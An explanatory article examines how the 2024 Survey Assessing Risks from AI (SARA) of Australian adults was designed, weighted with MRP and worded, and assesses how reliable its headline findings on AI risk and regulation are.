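# The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA): how the 2024 survey of Australian adults was designed

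## What SARA is, who ran it and what was published

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) is a survey of what people in Australia fear from artificial intelligence and what they want their government to do about it. Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, 1,141 adults living in Australia answered it online. The research group Ready Research and The University of Queensland (UQ) designed and ran the survey, and Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jess Graham reported the results.

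The questions covered 14 possible bad outcomes of AI, from biased decisions to autonomous weapons. Respondents also picked three AI priorities for the Australian Government and gave their views on a national regulator, a six-month pause in AI development and what might cause human extinction. The authors estimate that about 80% of Australian adults agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, a proposition taken from the extinction statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) built their newspaper-style account of the survey, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, around this result.

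### The researchers, the funder and the purpose

Peter Slattery, a research fellow at the behaviour-change group BehaviourWorks Australia, set up Ready Research. He did so "to pursue critical but neglected research topics", according to his staff profile there. He is not one of SARA's three authors, who were all employed by UQ. In March 2024, the university's website listed Noetel as a senior lecturer in psychology, Saeri as a research project manager and Graham as a research officer. UQ did the fieldwork using the survey software Qualtrics, and its research ethics office approved the project (number 2023/HE002257).

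The two partner organisations overlapped. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of AI risks, lists Noetel's affiliations as of August 2024 as Ready Research and UQ, and Saeri's as Ready Research and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the same ties held in January, neither partner was well placed to check the other's work independently.

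All three authors have continued to work on the subject. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Noetel, by then an associate professor, also wrote up a second wave of the Australian survey, SARA 2025, in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

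The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that serve the effective altruism movement, funded the 2024 survey. Members of the movement try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them rank an AI catastrophe among the gravest dangers facing humanity. The authors said they wanted to produce "evidence for action" that would help governments and companies make the decisions needed for safer AI.

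The fund's purpose does not prove that the numbers are wrong. A commercial panel company supplied the respondents, the authors disclosed who paid, and nothing in the public record suggests that the fund helped write the questions or analyse the results. Most policy research has funders with a similar purpose, since few people pay for a survey on a subject they think unimportant.

Still, the survey's purpose matters when interpreting its results. Someone had to decide which 14 outcomes to list, which government priorities to offer and how much to tell respondents about the costs of regulation. People who already believe that AI could be catastrophic might make those decisions differently from people who do not. The ethics approval does not show that the questionnaire was neutral, because ethics committees mainly protect participants, including their consent and privacy. The authors also went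 well beyond reporting opinion when they wrote that the Government "must urgently increase its capacity" to govern AI, a recommendation that survey percentages alone cannot justify.

An early doubt about the results came from a sympathetic audience. When the team posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one reader suspected that the survey had drawn out more concern than people really feel, because the answers were so close to the views of specialists in existential risk. A team member replied that the high figures were not very surprising, since members of the public had also given high estimates in an earlier forecasting tournament, and most people are poor at telling very small probabilities apart. The team member also admitted not knowing whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the trade-offs more salient. The survey's funding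 is a reason to check the wording of its questions for bias, but is not itself evidence of bias.

### Australia in early 2024

The fieldwork began in the same month that the Australian Government published its interim response on safe and responsible AI. A consultation the year before had drawn more than 500 submissions. In its response the Government planned to strengthen existing laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation, to develop a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and to set up an advisory body. It also raised mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models. Public opinion already had a part in the argument: the Government described low public trust as a "handbrake on business adoption, and public acceptance", in a passage that ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making,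 quotes. SARA's authors could also draw on earlier Australian work. They cited a 2020 Monash University study of attitudes to AI and two UQ studies of trust in it, one Australian (2020) and one global (2023), and they read all of these as showing the same mixture of ambivalence about the technology and a wish for firm rules. From the Monash study they took the further point that support for a national AI regulator had been high since at least 2020. So SARA did not discover the Australian appetite for regulation. Its newer contribution was to ask in detail about catastrophic risks, and to do so while the Government was still choosing between voluntary and binding measures. (The choice stayed open for some time. In September 2024 the Government released the voluntary standard together with a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, both of which the Gradient Institute's *Australian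 Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024) summarises.)

### Panels, quotas and estimates

The authors call SARA "nationally representative". What that phrase can mean depends on how the respondents came to be in the survey.

SARA's respondents came from the Online Research Unit's opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys, usually for a small reward. The Social Research Centre's *Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods* (2024) shows how such panels can work. Members followed a link from the panel's website to the questionnaire and were sent back at the end so that the panel could record a completed survey. One panel in that study valued a completion at about one dollar, probably in points that members save up for gift vouchers. SARA's respondents may have had different terms, but the basic arrangement is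 common. The weakness of opt-in panels is that nobody knows how likely any given Australian was to be in the pool. Most people never join one, and those who do may differ from their neighbours in ways that no form records, such as how much time they spend online or how readily they agree with survey statements.

A probability-based panel invites people chosen at random, from a list of addresses or telephone numbers for example, so that each person's chance of an invitation is known. Australia's best-known example is Life in Australia, which the Social Research Centre runs. About 75% to 80% of its invited members complete a typical survey. That figure somewhat overstates participation because it leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel, so the Centre also publishes a cumulative response rate that counts them. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee a perfect cross-section, but it lets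 researchers measure how many people were lost from a known starting sample.

SARA used quota sampling instead of random selection. The researchers set target numbers by gender, age group, and state or territory, and accepted respondents until each group was full. Tasmania, for instance, has a little over 2% of Australia's people, so a proportional quota in a sample of this size would be about 25 respondents. "Nationally representative" here means only that the sample resembles the country's population on those characteristics, so the Tasmanian respondents may not be typical of Tasmanians in other ways.

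SARA's published percentages estimate the share of all Australian adults who hold a view, which can differ from the share of respondents who expressed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the respondents have a university degree but only a third of adults do, and that 90% of graduates and 75% of everyone else agree with a statement. Then 82.5% of respondents agree, but weighting each group by its share of the adult population gives an estimate of 80%. The authors adjusted their results with a more elaborate method of this kind, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), using 2021 census figures on sex, age, state or territory, and education.

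### The published record

To check SARA, a reader can use a briefing, a newspaper-style article, a technical report, and the data with the code that turned them into estimates.

The briefing is the short summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has the main findings, about a page of policy recommendations and one paragraph on method that gives the dates, the panel company, the quotas and the census variables. Its text gives most findings as round fractions such as "8 in 10" or "4 in 10". It omits how many people started the survey and dropped out, how many the researchers excluded for careless answers, and what the respondents earned. It refers readers to the technical report and a project website for the full methods.

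The article came out in March 2024 in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. The science news site Phys.org reprinted it on 8 March and UQ on 11 March. In it, Noetel and colleagues put support for a new AI regulator at 86%, which is more exact than the briefing's "9 in 10". The article is less exact about the 80% in its title, which refers to "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". In the briefing, the same share of Australians endorse a statement about extinction, but a catastrophe can kill a great many people without causing extinction.

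The two accounts also differ on how many Australians want their country to play a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI. The article reports nine in ten and the briefing eight in ten. An estimate very near 85% could explain both, if one author rounded up and another down, but this is a guess. The discrepancy is small and changes no conclusion, but it shows why rounded figures are a poor basis for comparing SARA with other polls, where a difference of five or ten points may be the whole finding.

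With these two documents alone an outsider can recompute very little. One can work out the textbook margin of error for the 80% result,

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,141) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points either way. But that formula assumes a simple random draw from all adults, and SARA had no such draw. The result covers only the luck of sampling. It leaves out both the effect of the census adjustment and any error that comes from who joins an opt-in panel in the first place.

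The technical report is a longer account of the methods and results. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, a study from the Australian Institute of Criminology, lists it as *Survey assessing risks from artificial intelligence: Technical report*, written by Saeri, Noetel and Graham and published by Ready Research and UQ in 2024. The reference includes an identifier from SSRN, an online archive for papers that may not have been peer reviewed, so the technical report and the SARA preprint appear to be the same document. The printed identifier has six digits, while those of SSRN papers from that period have seven, so searching by title is more reliable. The search may also turn up the separate technical report for SARA 2025, which is easily confused with this one and was compiled on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research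 reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

In the forum discussion, a team member wrote that the data and code would go online "soon". Neither the briefing nor the article includes them, and the criminologists cite only the report, so it is unclear whether the data and code were ever published.

According to the same discussion, the team did the whole analysis in R, a free programming language for statistics, and estimated that the project took three people roughly two weeks of full-time work each, much of it in parallel. The team member therefore thought the survey would be cheap to repeat in another country, if that country had census figures to adjust against. Asked about India, the team member expected little trouble with the census but thought a representative sample would be hard to find, because an online questionnaire cannot reach people who do not read.

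To reproduce the Australian estimates, an outsider would need each respondent's answers, age, sex, state and education, the R scripts that specify the model, and the matching 2021 census table. Only the respondent data can't be rebuilt independently. With those data, a critic could compare the raw shares with the population estimates to see how much the adjustment changed the results, or fit a different model to see whether they still get the 80% figure.

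## From an online panel to estimates for all Australian adults

SARA used 1,141 sets of answers to describe some 20 million adults. Its quotas and its census adjustment, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), can both correct the make-up of the sample, but neither can correct for differences in opinion between panel members and other people of the same sex, age, state and education.

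### Who ends up in the sample

To be counted in SARA, a person had to come across the Online Research Unit's panel, join it, respond to the invitation and finish the questionnaire before the quotas filled. SARA's public summaries do not describe how the company finds its members, but the Social Research Centre collected such details from four unnamed Australian opt-in panels in 2022. All four advertised online and offline and used social media. One also worked with loyalty programs, and another recruited by telephone. Two disclosed how many members they had invited to a survey. One received 852 usable questionnaires from 8,952 invitations, and the other received 891 from 11,070. At those rates, SARA would have needed roughly 12,000 to 14,000 invitations.

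Quotas may not control combinations of characteristics. If the quotas for age and state are separate, a sample can have the right number of people over 65 and the right number of Tasmanians but hardly any Tasmanians over 65.

The summaries also don't mention attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that catch people who aren't reading. In its 2022 study, the Social Research Centre looked for opt-in respondents who rushed, gave the same answer to every question in a grid, or typed nonsense. It removed only 8 of about 3,450, though some of the panels also ran their own checks.

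Careless answers would affect some SARA results more than others. Suppose 5% of respondents click at random on a yes-or-no question. If 80% of the attentive respondents say yes, the overall result is 78.5%. If only 5% of them say yes, the overall result is about 7%. So random clicking cannot explain SARA's large majorities, although respondents who agree with everything could inflate them.

### Why education matters

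The researchers set no quota for education, but they did include it in the census adjustment. This matters because every quota can be full while the sample still has far too many graduates. How far that distorts the raw percentages depends on how differently graduates think, as this invented example shows:

| Group | Share of sample | Share of adults | Support for a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50% | 30% | 70% |
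| Everyone else | 50% | 70% | 85% |

The raw figure is 0.50 × 70 + 0.50 × 85 = 77.5%. Using the population shares gives 0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 85 = 80.5%. The three-point correction is the sample's excess of graduates (20 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in opinion between graduates and non-graduates (15 percentage points), or 0.20 × 15.

Real corrections for education are probably smaller. The four opt-in panels in the 2022 study had between 4.4 and 7.5 percentage points too many graduates before weighting, according to Pennay, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Results from the 2022 Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods (ACSSM)*. With an excess of 7.5 points, the same difference in opinion would move the result by only 1.1 points. (Samples recruited at random did worse on this count, with an excess of 10.5 to 25.2 points.)

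An education quota would still have helped, because it would have given the researchers more answers from people without degrees. An adjustment can only make the existing answers count for more.

### How MRP works

SARA's adjustment uses four characteristics at once. Two sexes, six age bands, eight states and territories and three levels of education would make 2 × 6 × 8 × 3 = 288 groups, with an average of about four respondents in each. Seven age bands and five levels of education would make 560 groups, with an average of about two. These are plausible divisions, not necessarily the ones SARA used. The Northern Territory has 0.93% of Australia's adults, so a proportional sample of 1,141 would include about 11 people from there. In the 288-group division, they would be spread over 36 groups, leaving at least 25 empty. In a group with a single respondent, the observed level of support can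 only be 0% or 100%.

MRP therefore estimates all the groups together. For a yes-or-no question, a standard model of the probability θⱼ that a person in group j agrees is

θⱼ = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁ × maleⱼ + Aⱼ + Sⱼ + Eⱼ).

β₀ sets the general level of agreement, and β₁ is the difference between men and women (maleⱼ is 1 for a group of men and 0 for a group of women). Aⱼ, Sⱼ and Eⱼ raise or lower the result for the group's age band, state and education. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. SARA's own model may have further terms, such as one that lets the effect of education vary with age.

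The model is "multilevel" because it also includes an assumption about the adjustments themselves. It treats the eight state adjustments as draws from one bell curve centred on zero,

S ~ Normal(0, σ²),

and does the same for age and for education, each with its own σ. The data determine how wide each curve is. If the states with many respondents all give similar answers, σ comes out small, and the model treats an odd result from a tiny state as probably a fluke.

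This is partial pooling. With states as the only grouping, and working directly in percentages, the estimate for a state is approximately a compromise between its own figure and the national one. The state's own figure gets the weight

n ÷ (n + v ÷ σ²),

where n is its number of respondents and v is the variance of individual answers. Suppose that national support is 80%, so v is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and that the states typically differ from the average by 5 points, so σ is 0.05 and v ÷ σ² is 64. If 6 of the 11 Northern Territory respondents agree, the raw figure is 55%. It gets a weight of 11 ÷ 75, or about 0.15, and the estimate is about 76%. New South Wales, with some 360 respondents and a raw figure of 78%, gets a weight of 0.85 and stays at about 78%. (All the percentages here are invented.)

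If only 55% of people in the Northern Territory really did agree, pooling would hide most of the territory's difference from the rest of the country. This would barely affect the national figure, because an error of 21 points for 0.93% of adults moves the total by only 0.2 points. But the risk of hiding real differences is a good reason to distrust MRP estimates for small states unless other evidence supports them.

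The last step is poststratification. The researchers multiply each group's estimate by Nⱼ, the number of adults in that group in the 2021 census, add up the results and divide by the total number of adults:

population estimate = Σ(Nⱼ × θⱼ) ÷ ΣNⱼ.

For the graduates and non-graduates above, this is (30 × 0.70 + 70 × 0.85) ÷ 100, which gives 80.5% again.

### How this differs from weighting each respondent

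The more familiar method is to weight each respondent. In the example, each graduate would count as 0.6 of a person (30 ÷ 50) and everyone else as 1.4, and the weighted average would also be 80.5%. The two methods can give different results when the groups are small. Weighting cannot produce an estimate for a group with no respondents, and it can make one respondent represent thousands of people. MRP applies the census counts to groups instead of individual respondents, and can estimate a group with no respondents from the patterns by age, state and education in the other groups. MRP is less convenient, because an analyst must fit the model again for each question but can use one set of weights for the whole survey.

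Weights can also draw on information that SARA did not have. The Social Research Centre's *Life in Australia™ methods* (2024) describes four steps for weighting surveys of that panel. The Centre first accounts for each person's chance of joining and staying in the panel, and then for their chance of being invited to the particular survey. Next, it estimates how likely each invited member was to respond, using attitudes and behaviour that members reported earlier. Finally, it matches the sample to the population, which is the only one of the four steps that SARA's census adjustment covers.

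MRP has a good record at estimating opinion in small areas from a national poll, the task researchers developed it for. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little set out the approach in *Poststratification into Many Categories Using Hierarchical Logistic Regression* (1997). David Park, Gelman and Joseph Bafumi tested it on polls from the 1988 and 1992 American presidential elections in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (2004), and their estimates were closer to the actual state results than those from the usual alternatives. The Social Research Centre notes that in Australia, the polling company YouGov used MRP to correctly predict that the Treasurer would lose his seat in 2022.

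Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton were less optimistic in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* (2013). They tested MRP on a wider range of opinions and found that its accuracy varied greatly between questions. It was more accurate where opinion differed strongly between states and where known facts about the states predicted those differences. Their warning applies mainly to state estimates, while SARA's headline results are national. A national figure depends less on pooling than on whether the respondents in each group resemble the people they represent.

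### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error of ±2.3 percentage points for SARA's 80% result (±2.9 for a 50% result) assumes a simple random sample. Weighting an unrepresentative sample usually widens the margin because some answers count for more than others. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. For the four opt-in panels in the 2022 study, it was between 63% and 80% of the number of respondents. With the same loss, SARA would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 720 to 920 people, and its margin at 80% would be ±2.6 to ±2.9 points. Weighting can also reduce precision in surveys that use random panels, such as the Lowy Institute's *2025 Report* (2025), which gives a design effect of 1.23, meaning 23% more variance than in a simple random sample.

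Published margins of error do not always account for the smaller effective sample. YouGov (2025) used MRP for an online poll of 5,007 Australians and reported a margin of ±1.4 points for an effective sample of 2,922. The textbook formula gives ±1.8 points for 2,922 people and ±1.4 for the full 5,007.

A 95% confidence interval normally means that if researchers kept drawing random samples from the population, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure. Because SARA used an opt-in panel, its intervals instead show how precisely the model estimates opinion if the model is right, and roughly how much the results might change with another 1,141 people from the same panel.

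All of SARA's population estimates depend on the assumption that, within each combination of sex, age, state and education, people who joined the panel and answered hold the same mix of opinions as those who did not. If panel members in every group were five percentage points more likely to fear AI than other people in the same group, the estimate would be five points too high, regardless of the sample size or the quality of the model. People who answer online surveys for rewards may use AI more than others do, or may worry more about a machine taking over such work, and these differences could bias the results in opposite directions.

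SARA's adjustment does not include language, which could bias its estimates. About 29% of Australian adults speak a language other than English at home, and all eight surveys in the 2022 study underrepresented them by 10 to 15 percentage points. If SARA's sample had a similar shortfall, and these people's answers to a question differed from other Australians' by 10 percentage points, the national estimate would be off by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

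Random panels rely on a milder version of the same assumption. In the 2022 study, the cumulative response rate for Life in Australia was only 5.6%. The Social Research Centre concedes that the classical theory of random sampling is no longer defensible for either type of survey, except in official statistics. Researchers therefore need evidence to judge how much worse opt-in panels are.

### How accurate opt-in panels have been in Australia

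The Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods was designed to answer this question. In November and December 2022, the Social Research Centre put largely the same questions about health, work, habits and attitudes to eight samples of adults and weighted them all the same way. It then compared the results with benchmarks, mostly from the Australian Bureau of Statistics. For each question, the researchers calculated the average gap, in percentage points, between the survey and the benchmark across the possible answers. The table shows the average of these gaps over 13 measures of attitudes, health and behaviour, and over all 19 measures, which also include characteristics such as income and marital status.

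| Sample | Respondents | Average error, 13 measures | Average error, all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life in Australia, mostly online | 582 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Random mobile numbers, telephone interview | 803 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Random mobile numbers, text-message invitation | 599 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Life in Australia, video interview | 600 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Opt-in panel 1 | 850 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| Opt-in panel 2 | 852 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
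| Opt-in panel 3 | 891 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Opt-in panel 4 | 853 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

On the 13 measures, the opt-in panels were off by 6.9 points on average and the probability-based samples by 6.4. Three of the opt-in panels were more accurate than two of the probability-based samples. The Centre owns Life in Australia and paid for most of the study, so it had a stake in the comparison, but such a close result hardly favours its panel. Pennay and colleagues also report that opt-in panels had been catching up since a similar study in 2015. On seven measures common to both studies, the average error of three opt-in panels fell from 5.9 to 4.5 points, while that of Life in Australia fell from 3.9 to 3.6. An interview through Life in Australia also cost almost three times as much as one through an opt-in panel. SARA's choice of an opt-in panel was reasonable for a small team with a modest grant.

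Weighting to census data changed the four opt-in panels' average error on the 13 measures by no more than half a point, and it made the error slightly larger for two of them. The weights covered language and household size as well as age, gender, education and location, so they used more information than SARA did. They were ordinary weights, not MRP, but for national figures MRP also can't correct for differences that the census variables don't capture.

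Such differences were large in Panel 1. After weighting, about 22.5% of its respondents smoked daily, compared with a benchmark of 10.7%, and about 19% showed signs of serious mental illness, compared with 7.8%. Its members were not typical of other Australians with the same census characteristics.

Only a few of the questions measured attitudes, as many of SARA's do, and the opt-in panels did badly on one of them. In the benchmark, 61% of adults strongly agreed that multiculturalism is good for society, compared with about 26% in panel 3, the most accurate opt-in panel overall. Even with "agree" and "strongly agree" combined, panel 3 was about 16 points below the benchmark. The questionnaire's format may explain part of this gap. The samples that spoke to an interviewer came much closer to the benchmark than those that answered on a screen, and people may give more generous answers to a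 person. SARA's respondents also answered on a screen, so their answers to its attitude questions could be affected in the same way.

A larger sample would not have helped much. SARA's standard error for an estimate of 80% is about 1.2 points. If its bias were 6.9 points, the average for the opt-in panels, its typical total error would be √(6.9² + 1.2²) ≈ 7.0 points. With four times as many respondents, that would only fall to about 6.9.

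If SARA's 80% were off by as much as the multiculturalism result, the true figure would be between 64% and 96%, still a majority. An error that large could easily reverse a closer result, such as the 4 in 10 who support the development of AI against the 3 in 10 who oppose it. No official benchmark exists for Australians' views on AI, so the 2022 study can suggest how large SARA's errors might be, but not whether its figures are too high or too low.

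## How the questions were framed and what each format found

SARA's respondents rated possible outcomes of AI, gave their views on policies and picked priorities from a list. These formats measure different things, which helps explain why the same people overwhelmingly backed a regulator but split evenly on whether AI will do more good than harm.

In their two public summaries, the authors paraphrased the questions instead of printing them, and they chose different results for each:

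| Question | Briefing | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from AI as a global priority | 8 in 10 | 80%, but for "catastrophic risks" |
| A national AI regulator | 9 in 10 | 86% |
| Australian leadership abroad | 8 in 10 | Nine in ten |
| A six-month pause | Not in the text | Two-thirds |
| Developing AI | 4 in 10 support, 3 in 10 oppose | Not in the text |
| Net effect of AI | 4 in 10 good, 4 in 10 harm | Not in the text |
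| Extinction from AI within 50 years | About 1 in 3 say at least "moderately likely" | Not in the text |

The article's text therefore tells readers about the large majorities for action but not about the divided opinions on AI itself.

Several questions closely resemble ones from earlier American surveys. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults, and the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the exact wording and answer options. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the answers with MRP, as SARA later did. The briefing cites a source only for the extinction statement. The other borrowings are inferred from shared wording, which is very close in some cases.

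### Concern about 14 outcomes

Of the 14 outcomes, respondents were most concerned about AI systems that are not safe, not trustworthy and not aligned with human values. Job losses, cyber attacks, lethal autonomous weapons and failures of critical infrastructure also ranked high. AI-assisted surveillance and biased decisions ranked lowest.

The top outcome, unsafe or untrustworthy AI, is also one of the broadest, which may explain some of its lead. Someone annoyed by an unreliable chatbot and someone who fears a machine takeover could both say they worry about it. It would also cover a power cut caused by a faulty AI system, although infrastructure failure was listed separately.

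Its wording probably comes from the American survey, which included the challenge "Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Zhang and Dafoe's list of 13 challenges also covered AI-assisted surveillance, cyber attacks, lethal autonomous weapons and failures of critical systems. The SARA researchers evidently changed the list, since theirs mentioned biological weapons and the American one did not.

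The American respondents instead each saw five of the 13 challenges, chosen at random, with a short explanation of each. They estimated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then worldwide, and then rated how important it was to manage the challenge carefully. The table shows how many gave each challenge at least a 60% chance in the United States.

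| Outcome | Americans who thought it likely | Concern in SARA |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 58% | Among the lowest |
| Cyber attacks | 56% | High |
| Job losses | 48% | High |
| Unsafe, untrustworthy or misaligned AI | 46% | Highest |
| Bias (in hiring) | 46% | Among the lowest |
| Autonomous weapons | 38% | High |
| Failure of critical systems | 37% | High |

Respondents to the American survey rated surveillance the most likely of 13 challenges, but in SARA it ranked near the bottom for concern. Differences between the countries and the years between the surveys may explain part of this, but people can also be more concerned about an unlikely disaster than a probable nuisance. For example, the American description of critical failures included the possible death of 10% or more of humanity, which would make such an event seem both less likely and more frightening. SARA's ranking therefore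 does not show which outcomes Australians expect.

"Concern" is also ambiguous. In an American YouGov poll, 46% of people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that these people could have meant that this was probable, that it would be terrible or that they felt anxious about it. Its own poll asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% worried only a little or not at all. SARA's respondents may also have ranked fears that they sincerely hold but seldom think about.

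### Support for AI and expected good or harm

Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans, "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?" The options ranged from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with a neutral option and "I don't know". About 41% were in favour and 22% were against. SARA's results were similar but showed more opposition, with 4 in 10 Australians in favour, 3 in 10 against and about 3 in 10 neither for nor against. The Americans had just read a definition of AI and five everyday uses, such as translating languages, diagnosing diseases and blocking spam, which may have made them more favourable.

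The briefing presents these figures as a sign that Australians are "skeptical of the promise of artificial intelligence". But supporters outnumber opponents, so "divided" would be a fairer description.

SARA's respondents split evenly on whether AI will do more good or harm, with 4 in 10 on each side. Different wording could easily have tilted this result either way, as answers to this kind of question can vary widely. In early 2023 Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm and 46% equal amounts of both. In Rethink Priorities' poll a few months later, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations, so people with a slight leaning had less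 reason to choose the middle.

### Choosing three priorities

When respondents chose three priorities for the Australian Government, "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. At least one in four people also chose each of the following:

- auditing AI models for safety before release
- making AI companies liable for harm
- preventing AI from causing human extinction
- reducing job losses
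- making sure people know when AI produced the content they see

A forced choice has a clear advantage over asking about each proposal separately, because respondents can't make everything a priority, but it mainly shows how the options compare. When each person chooses three options from a list of 12, the percentages add up to 300, and random choices would give each option about 25%. The most popular option could therefore fall well short of a majority. In a later press release, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety wrote that "most respondents" had chosen preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. The researchers' summaries state only that this option ranked first.

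Two options on the list also overlap, since human extinction is itself a catastrophic outcome. Suppose 40% of respondents chose the broad catastrophe option and 25% chose extinction. The share who made catastrophe a priority in some form could then be anywhere from 40%, if everyone who chose extinction also chose the broad option, to 65%, if nobody chose both. Overlap can divide responses between two similar options, or let people who fear catastrophe use two of their three choices on it, which pushes other concerns down the list.

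The word "dangerous" makes the leading option even broader, because it includes harms short of catastrophe, such as those from a faulty medical device. Audits and liability are also ways to prevent dangerous outcomes, so people who wanted the same thing could have chosen prevention, one of the ways to achieve it, or both.

Noetel and colleagues concluded that Australians would rather the Government put preventing such outcomes ahead of "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone". The ranking supports this as a statement about totals, but a respondent could choose both and never had to trade one for the other. (SARA 2025 did make people choose between managing risks and driving innovation, as Noetel reported.)

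One forum reader was puzzled that people who wanted such strict controls mostly supported developing AI. A team member suggested that people like technology but, when asked about government, want it to keep them safe. By the same reasoning, Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons. The team member called the explanation a weak hypothesis, but the two results don't contradict each other, because people can support developing a technology and still want it strictly controlled.

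### A regulator, a pause and leadership abroad

SARA found 86% support for regulation by a national government body, which the question compared with the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the agency that regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia. SARA also describes this result as support for a *new* body, which is a slightly different proposal, because someone could want national regulation but prefer to leave it to an existing agency.

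The comparison helps people picture an abstract proposal. It also suggests that AI, like a medicine, is useful but needs checking before sale. People may judge the proposed regulator partly by the existing agency's reputation, so a comparison with a less well-regarded agency might have drawn less support.

American pollsters have used the same kind of comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and their results vary widely. In January 2023, Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices" and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and estimated 70% in favour, 21% opposed and 9% unsure. A November 2022 poll by Harris and the nonprofit MITRE found 82% support, but it asked about government regulation of AI in general, without the FDA comparison.

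Wording alone does not easily explain the 15-point gap between Monmouth and Rethink Priorities. The gap is larger among people who took a side, with 57% support in Monmouth's poll (55 ÷ 96) and 77% in Rethink Priorities' (70 ÷ 91). Monmouth's description of machines that think for themselves should, if anything, have increased support for regulation. The samples also differed. Monmouth had 805 respondents, while Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of study participants, and adjusted for factors including party affiliation and income. AI was also much more prominent in the news by April, after an open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

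Given these differences, SARA's higher figure does not show that Australians support a regulator more than Americans do. But all three American polls also found majority support, so the comparison with medicines probably does not explain SARA's majority by itself.

SARA asked about a six-month pause, the same length the open letter proposed. Noetel and colleagues report that two-thirds of Australians would support a pause "to allow regulators to catch up". If the question included that purpose, it gave respondents a reason to agree. The article mentions no opposing reason, such as delays to useful medical tools.

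American polls on the open letter suggest that such details matter somewhat. YouGov tried three versions of its question and found 58% to 61% support. One version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% in support, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Its researchers thought the more neutral wording might explain the lower support, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short opposing argument and still found 60% support. Different samples or answer options could explain part of the gap. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one under every wording.

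The result on leadership abroad is less clear, because the two summaries differ in substance as well as in the number. According to the briefing, people want Australia to lead "the international development and governance of AI", while according to the article they want it to play "a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI development". People could want Australia to help write the rules without wanting it to lead the development of the technology. Neither summary explains the difference. The federal MP Kate Chaney repeated the article's figure of nine in ten in *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), a discussion paper that links to a university version of the article. Until the exact question and percentage are confirmed, "at least 8 in 10 want Australia to take a leading international role" is the safer wording.

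### Extinction as a priority and as a possibility

The signatories of the extinction statement include leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies. According to the briefing, the 8 in 10 Australians who endorse it "agree with AI experts, technology leaders, and world political leaders". If respondents saw those backers named, some may have deferred to authority on a subject they knew little about, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). If they didn't see the names, the 80% is stronger evidence of people's own opinions.

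Later accounts broadened the result. The article's text replaces extinction with "catastrophic risks", and its title uses only "AI risk", which could include biased hiring software. Australians for AI Safety repeated the title's wording. These changes misstate what people agreed to, though they probably don't exaggerate how many agree, since someone who wants the world to prevent extinction would presumably also want it to prevent lesser catastrophes. The article also changed "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war to "on par with" them, although problems can be on the same list of priorities without being equally important.

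People can agree with the statement without expecting AI to kill everyone, just as they insure their houses without expecting a fire. About one in three Australians considered extinction from AI within 50 years at least "moderately likely". Even if all of them were among the 80% who agreed with the statement, another 47% of adults (80 − 33) must have agreed while thinking extinction less likely than that.

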